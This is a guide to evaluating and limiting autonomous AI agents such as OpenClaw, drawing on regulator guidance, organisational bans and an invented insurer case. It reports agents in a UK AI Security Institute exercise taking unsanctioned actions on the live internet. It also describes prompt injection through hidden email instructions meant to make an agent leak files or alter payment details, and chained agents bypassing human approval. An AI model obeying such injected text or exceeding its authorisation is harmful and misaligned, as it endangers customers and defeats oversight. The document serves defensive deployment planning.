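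4. What did the tests show? IMDA advises operators to set pass and fail criteria before deployment, since it is tempting to adjust them once the results are in. It also recommends testing what happens when a person refuses. An agent that receives the request "clean up the folder" should show what it would delete, wait for an answer, and leave the files alone if the answer is no.
5. Who answers for the agent? This should be one named person who can stop it without asking anyone. In a 2026 survey that the security company Zenity paid for, only 15 per cent of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, according to Business Wire. The owner also needs records. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70 per cent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49 per cent can audit every action.
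6. Would a simpler tool do? The joint guidance advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes altogether. *Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends comparing the plans that would do the job by how much authority each needs, and only then trimming the permissions of the chosen one.

The last question depends on the earlier answers, because the operator can't compare an agent with a web form until she knows what access the agent needs. But if a form would obviously be enough, she can end the evaluation on the first day.

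| Outcome | When it fits | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No outside limit blocks an irreversible worst action, nobody will own the agent, or a simpler tool does the job | A recorded reason and an approved alternative for staff |
| Trial with synthetic data | The benefit or the necessary access is still uncertain | Invented records, test accounts, an isolated machine and an end date |
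| Limited use with approvals | The tests passed, and a person can properly check the few harmful actions that remain | Real data for one task, with a named owner |
| Wider use | Records from limited use show few errors and no breach of the limits | A fresh decision for each new task, tool or data source |

An agent may skip the trial if its task involves nothing confidential and every action is reversible, such as sorting public reports into folders, but it should still not go straight to wider use. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary, reports that the guidance recommends progressive deployment, starting with lower-risk tasks. Each step needs its own evidence, because an agent that drafts letters well may still handle payments badly.

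### Singapore's case study

IMDA's case study, published on 14 May 2026, applies Singapore's general framework for governing agents, released that January, to OpenClaw. Two government bodies, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), contributed practical experience, as did companies including Grab, Microsoft, Tencent, AIDX and Stability Solutions. The contributors had used the software, which makes the advice more practical than most. Some also had a commercial interest, since AIDX tests AI applications for businesses, and Microsoft and Tencent sell cloud services and AI products.

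IMDA advises operators to assess and limit the risks at the start, make people accountable, apply technical controls, and prepare the staff who will use the agent. It encourages experimentation and says autonomous agents should be used with clear limits, accountability and safeguards.

IMDA separates three settings: personal or developer experiments, internal business use, and agents that face customers or the public. The same scheduling agent might waste a developer's afternoon, expose colleagues' calendars in an office, or take instructions from anyone on a public website. IMDA says that each setting has its own risk threshold and that higher-risk business settings need stronger safeguards. It doesn't list separate controls for each setting, so the operator has to work out which ones hers needs.

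IMDA's firmest advice is to avoid OpenClaw "in its open-source form" in mission-critical environments. For businesses, these include core production systems, systems that must always be available, and any system that handles sensitive data, so even a small personnel database would qualify. For individuals, they include financial transactions and sensitive personal data. IMDA says these environments need enterprise-grade systems, including ones with built-in identity management, policy enforcement and data governance.

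It is unclear whether an operator who adds those controls to OpenClaw herself would satisfy IMDA. The word "built-in" suggests that IMDA wants a finished product, but IMDA also mentions NVIDIA's NemoClaw as a more secure version. One of IMDA's reasons, that OpenClaw is experimental and unhardened, predates version 2.0 and the Trail of Bits audit. The audit weakens this reason somewhat, but the defaults are still permissive.

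IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, but says that accepting the risks should be "an intentional decision" and not the result of overlooked defaults. A company that has a dated record of who accepted which risk and why meets this standard better than one that installed the agent with the same settings without considering the risks. The record doesn't make the agent any safer at deployment, but a later reviewer can use it to see which assumptions to check, such as that the agent's mailbox contains nothing confidential.

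### Microsoft's more cautious advice

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) says that the right decision for most environments may be not to deploy OpenClaw. Microsoft advises teams to evaluate it only if they have a legitimate need, and to treat it as untrusted code that holds lasting credentials. It considers OpenClaw unsuitable for any standard personal or work computer.

For teams that go ahead, Microsoft and IMDA recommend much the same precautions: an isolated machine, accounts created only for the agent, non-sensitive data, monitoring, and a plan to rebuild. This is not surprising, since Microsoft contributed to IMDA's study. However, Microsoft accepts a dedicated virtual machine as isolation, while IMDA warns that one may not be enough without further safeguards, such as limits on outbound connections.

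Microsoft also argues that self-hosting leaves the organisation with security work that the vendor of a managed platform would do. Microsoft sells managed assistants and ties most of its recommended safeguards to its own security products, so it benefits if readers accept this argument. But other security companies agree about the risk. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Sophos considers OpenClaw safe only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data, and expects even experienced organisations to find it hard to configure.

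Microsoft's presumption suits a hospital or a bank, where the agent's machine can probably reach other people's records. A developer with a spare laptop is better served by IMDA's, since a ban would prevent learning and protect very little.

### What organisations have decided

The University of Helsinki (2026) prohibited OpenClaw and similar personal agents on its centrally managed devices from 7 May 2026, because the risk exceeded what the university was willing to accept. It had already found installations on those devices but no damage. It also banned IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot by name, since an open-source project can reappear under a new name. Researchers who study AI can apply to a dean for permission. They must use an isolated environment, dedicated accounts with limited rights, and only fully open or synthetic data.

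UCLA Health's *Note on Agentic AI Tools* sets a broader restriction. The Californian hospital system does not authorise OpenClaw or the equivalent tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, because it regards the access they need as "inherently dangerous". The note mentions no exception for research and directs staff to a list of approved AI applications.

Two Chinese state-owned banks chose to build their own agents. *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Postal Savings Bank of China launched PSBC-Claw, which is based on a different open-source agent, JiuwenClaw. The bank uses it internally to monitor information, warn of risks and follow technical developments, and plans to extend it to administration, operations, credit services and risk management. Agricultural Bank of China's agent, ABCClaw, cross-checks data on green projects and writes due diligence reports for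 lending staff.

Postal Savings Bank began with monitoring, where a mistake produces a bad alert but moves no money. One of the bank's researchers recommended small pilots like this, expanded only after they prove effective. The bank's planned move into credit would be a much larger step, because an error there can affect a customer's loan. Jiang describes the agent's security controls but gives no test results, so the case is better evidence of how a bank can stage a deployment than of how safe this one is.

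These announcements came weeks after Chinese authorities warned the largest banks against installing OpenClaw on office devices, The Star reported. The banks could follow that warning and still use an agent, because they chose the software, the tasks and the controls themselves.

### An invented case: an insurer's claims inbox

In this invented example, a household insurer receives 200 claim emails a day. Its claims handlers spend about five minutes on each, copying the policy number, date, cause and amount into the claims system. The insurer wants an agent to read the emails and draft the entries, which a handler will check before they become live claims.

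The worst plausible attack is an email attachment with hidden instructions, which might tell the agent to send other customers' files to an outside address or change the bank details on someone else's claim. A plausible mistake is a wrong date that leads the company to refuse a valid claim. The company can reopen a claim and may recover a payment, but it can't take back leaked files.

The task needs read access to one mailbox, the ability to look up a policy by its number, and permission to add drafts to a queue. It doesn't need a shell, a web browser, outgoing email or write access to live claims.

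| Question | Default OpenClaw | Hardened, self-hosted OpenClaw | Managed commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | Leaks or changes anything the handler's account can reach | Adds false drafts, or puts one customer's data in another's draft | The same as the hardened agent if the company restricts its logins; otherwise anything those logins open |
| Data and systems | The whole computer and every connected account | One mailbox, the policy lookup and the draft queue | The same three, though the vendor may also store copies |
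| Limits outside the model | The rights of the handler's account | Tool policy, separate virtual machine, narrow logins and a short list of permitted addresses | Narrow logins, plus isolation that the vendor runs |
| Tests | Fails the forbidden reads | The company can run every test and repeat it after each update | The company can test logins and results, but depends on the vendor's evidence for the rest |
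| Who answers | In practice, whoever installed it | The claims manager, with the company's own staff fixing flaws | The claims manager, with a vendor that has duties under a contract |

The company should refuse the default installation because a stranger could use an email to reach every file the handler can open. The decision on the other two depends on whether a simpler tool would do the job.

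A fixed program would be enough for most claims. It can fetch each email, pass the text to a model that has no tools, and put the four fields the model returns in the draft queue. The model can't choose an action, so a hidden instruction can corrupt that one draft and do little else. Suppose this program handles 150 of the 200 emails correctly in tests. The other 50 have missing policy numbers or several attachments, and an agent that can look things up might help with those.

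Those 50 emails take handlers 250 minutes a day. If checking an agent's draft takes two minutes, the agent saves two and a half hours a day. That saving has to justify the agent's hardening, monthly retests and supervision. If the company had skipped the question about simpler tools, it would have counted all 200 emails and estimated a saving of ten hours.

The company therefore decides to:

- run the fixed program on routine claims;
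- test both the hardened agent and the managed product for six weeks on invented versions of the difficult ones;
- keep claims that involve injuries out of the project altogether, because they include medical details;
- allow limited use of the managed product on real claims if it passes.

The company prefers the managed product because it has nobody who can review and install an urgent OpenClaw fix within a day or two, and because IMDA advises against the open-source version where data is sensitive. If the vendor can't confine its product to the draft queue and block web access, handlers will continue to process the 50 emails themselves, because saving two and a half hours a day doesn't justify a wider risk to customers' files. Even the limited version goes further than the joint guidance advises, so the company records its reasons.

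It also agrees in advance when to withdraw the agent:

- Real data reaches an unapproved address, or the agent writes anything outside the draft queue.
- Handlers miss more than one in ten of the errors that the company deliberately plants in drafts.
- The vendor changes the model or the product's permissions, and nobody repeats the tests within a week.
- The claims manager leaves and no one takes over.
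- The agent saves less than an hour a day over a month.

The planted errors matter most in daily use, because the design relies on handlers reading the drafts, and people who see many correct drafts may stop checking. The claims manager can stop the agent without approval, but needs the security team's agreement to restart it. If the company withdraws the agent, it also has to delete the agent's accounts and revoke its logins, because an agent can otherwise keep its access long after anyone uses it. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) found that only 21 per cent of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

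### Limiting autonomy as well as access

Suppose the limited use goes well, and the insurer adds a second agent that approves drafts for claims below €500. The first agent can only write drafts, and the second can only read them and release small payments, so each has the least privilege its task requires. Together, however, they allow a fraudulent email to lead to a payment without anyone seeing it.

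Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege misses such cases because it examines one identity's permissions at a time. An agent may have no access to a sensitive record but still approve another agent's access to it, or it may influence what another agent does. Parisel proposes "least autonomy" as an addition to least privilege. A system satisfies it under three conditions:

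- No agent combines powers from parts of the organisation that are too far apart, whether it holds them directly or reaches them through other agents.
- The operator has explicitly authorised every significant route by which one agent can influence another.
- No group of agents can together get around a required approval or connect areas that policy keeps separate.

To measure how far apart two actions are, Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0 and its divisions and departments below. For actions on two different resources *a* and *b*, the distance is:

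*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the lowest part of the tree that contains both resources. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and increases with the resources' sensitivity. In the paper's example, one agent writes audit evidence in Operations and reads legal records in Corporate. The lowest part that contains both is the whole organisation, so *D* is 0, and with *F* at 1.75 the distance is 0.875. The example's limit for a single agent is 0.5, so this agent fails even though it never interacts with another.

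One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The model keeps only links whose actions span at least a chosen distance, 0.21875 in the example.

This threshold would miss the insurer's problem. If the draft queue and the payment records both belong to a claims department at depth 3, the distance between them is 1.75 × 2^−7, or about 0.014. The model would discard the link between the two agents, even though it leads from a stranger's email to the company's money. A lower threshold would keep this link, but also many harmless ones. The paper calculates its results for an invented organisation and doesn't test whether the method prevents incidents.

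The argument is still sound, and an operator with a few agents can apply it without the formula. She can draw an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output, then look for any path from untrusted text to an irreversible action that no person reviews. The joint guidance describes a similar failure, in which an attacker takes over a scheduling component used by a support agent and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The insurer can prevent this by having a person approve payments, or by paying small claims automatically only after fixed checks that no model can change.

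Parisel uses "autonomy" to mean the combined authority of agents. The word more often means how much an agent does before a person checks its work, and operators should limit that too. IMDA advises operators not to leave an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially if it can run commands or use accounts, and suggests limiting how long it may operate. The insurer could run its agent only during office hours and have it stop after each email, so that a hijacked agent would have minutes to do harm instead of a weekend.

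### Objections and replies

**Bans lead people to hide their use of agents.** Imperial College London's *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?* argues that a banned technology "fragments into less-governed, harder-to-monitor variants", and recommends sandboxed pilots instead. An employee who hides an agent will probably run it in the most dangerous way, under their own login with the default settings.

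Surveys show that many people ignore such rules. The software company PagerDuty paid for a survey of 1,250 people at large companies, reported in its *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). Of those who had used AI in their jobs, 66 per cent had used tools they believed their employer did not allow. In a study of 1,017 US desk workers by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, reported in Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned*, 28.3 per cent said they would keep using AI after a ban and another 14.5 per cent said they might. Both surveys asked about AI tools in general, and a chatbot is much less risky than an agent with shell access.

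The evidence on agents comes mainly from companies that sell ways to control them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the data-management company AvePoint, found that 21.1 per cent of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* reports that Token Security observed OpenClaw or its variants on employee devices in up to 22 per cent of the customer environments it monitors.

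These figures show that a ban alone won't end hidden use, but they can't show that bans increase it, because none compares organisations with and without bans. A ban works better if staff also have a permitted alternative, as in Helsinki, and can report an existing installation without punishment. The organisation should also look for agents. Microsoft has published searches that find programs with OpenClaw's current or former names, though they would miss a renamed copy.

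**Hardening reduces the usefulness that justified deploying the agent.** CyberArk's *Illusion of control* claims that requiring approval for sensitive data and banning high-risk tasks eliminates most of an agent's business value. CyberArk sells identity security and so has an interest in this claim, but in the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, a strict policy did lower the success rate of every agent tested.

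How much an operator loses by hardening an agent depends on the task. The owner of the coding assistant in Parkinson and colleagues' example loses nothing by removing every tool except the two the assistant needs. The insurer loses little by limiting its agent to drafts, because a handler was going to check the entries anyway. Such review is already common in the Token Security survey, where 53 per cent of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier ones, while only 13 per cent run them fully autonomously. If a task needs unrestricted access to sensitive systems, hardening will make the agent useless for it. The operator should then refuse the task, because it requires a risk she has already decided not to take.

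The concern that commercial products may be no safer than open-source agents is partly justified. IBM's testers broke through the protections of two proprietary agents, and UCLA Health bans commercial agents along with OpenClaw. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. They did this without escaping their sandbox, because they could already do more than the institute had meant to authorise. Agents are more likely to behave this way in a cybersecurity exercise than in office work, but a managed product with overly broad logins has the same weakness.

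The Zenity-funded survey, described in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), also covered more than open-source agents and doesn't show which kind is safer. A good managed product gives the customer a contract, central updates and a vendor to call after an incident. These are valuable to a company with few security staff, but they don't limit what the agent can do. The insurer should run the same forbidden-action tests on the managed product as on its own installation, and should reject a vendor that will neither permit them nor provide equivalent evidence.

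**A checklist can give false assurance.** In the Token Security survey, for example, 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident that they could see all their agents, yet 82 per cent had recently found ones they didn't know about. A manager who sees a completed form may stop asking questions, and a team under pressure may tick a box just because a setting exists.

An operator can reduce this risk by accepting only test results as answers and by having someone outside the project repeat a few of the tests. She can also give every approval an expiry date, so the agent stops unless someone renews it. The questions can still miss a danger nobody has thought of, so she should give more weight to the worst plausible action than to the number of controls that passed. If she could not accept that action happening once, she should remove the access that makes it possible or not deploy the agent.
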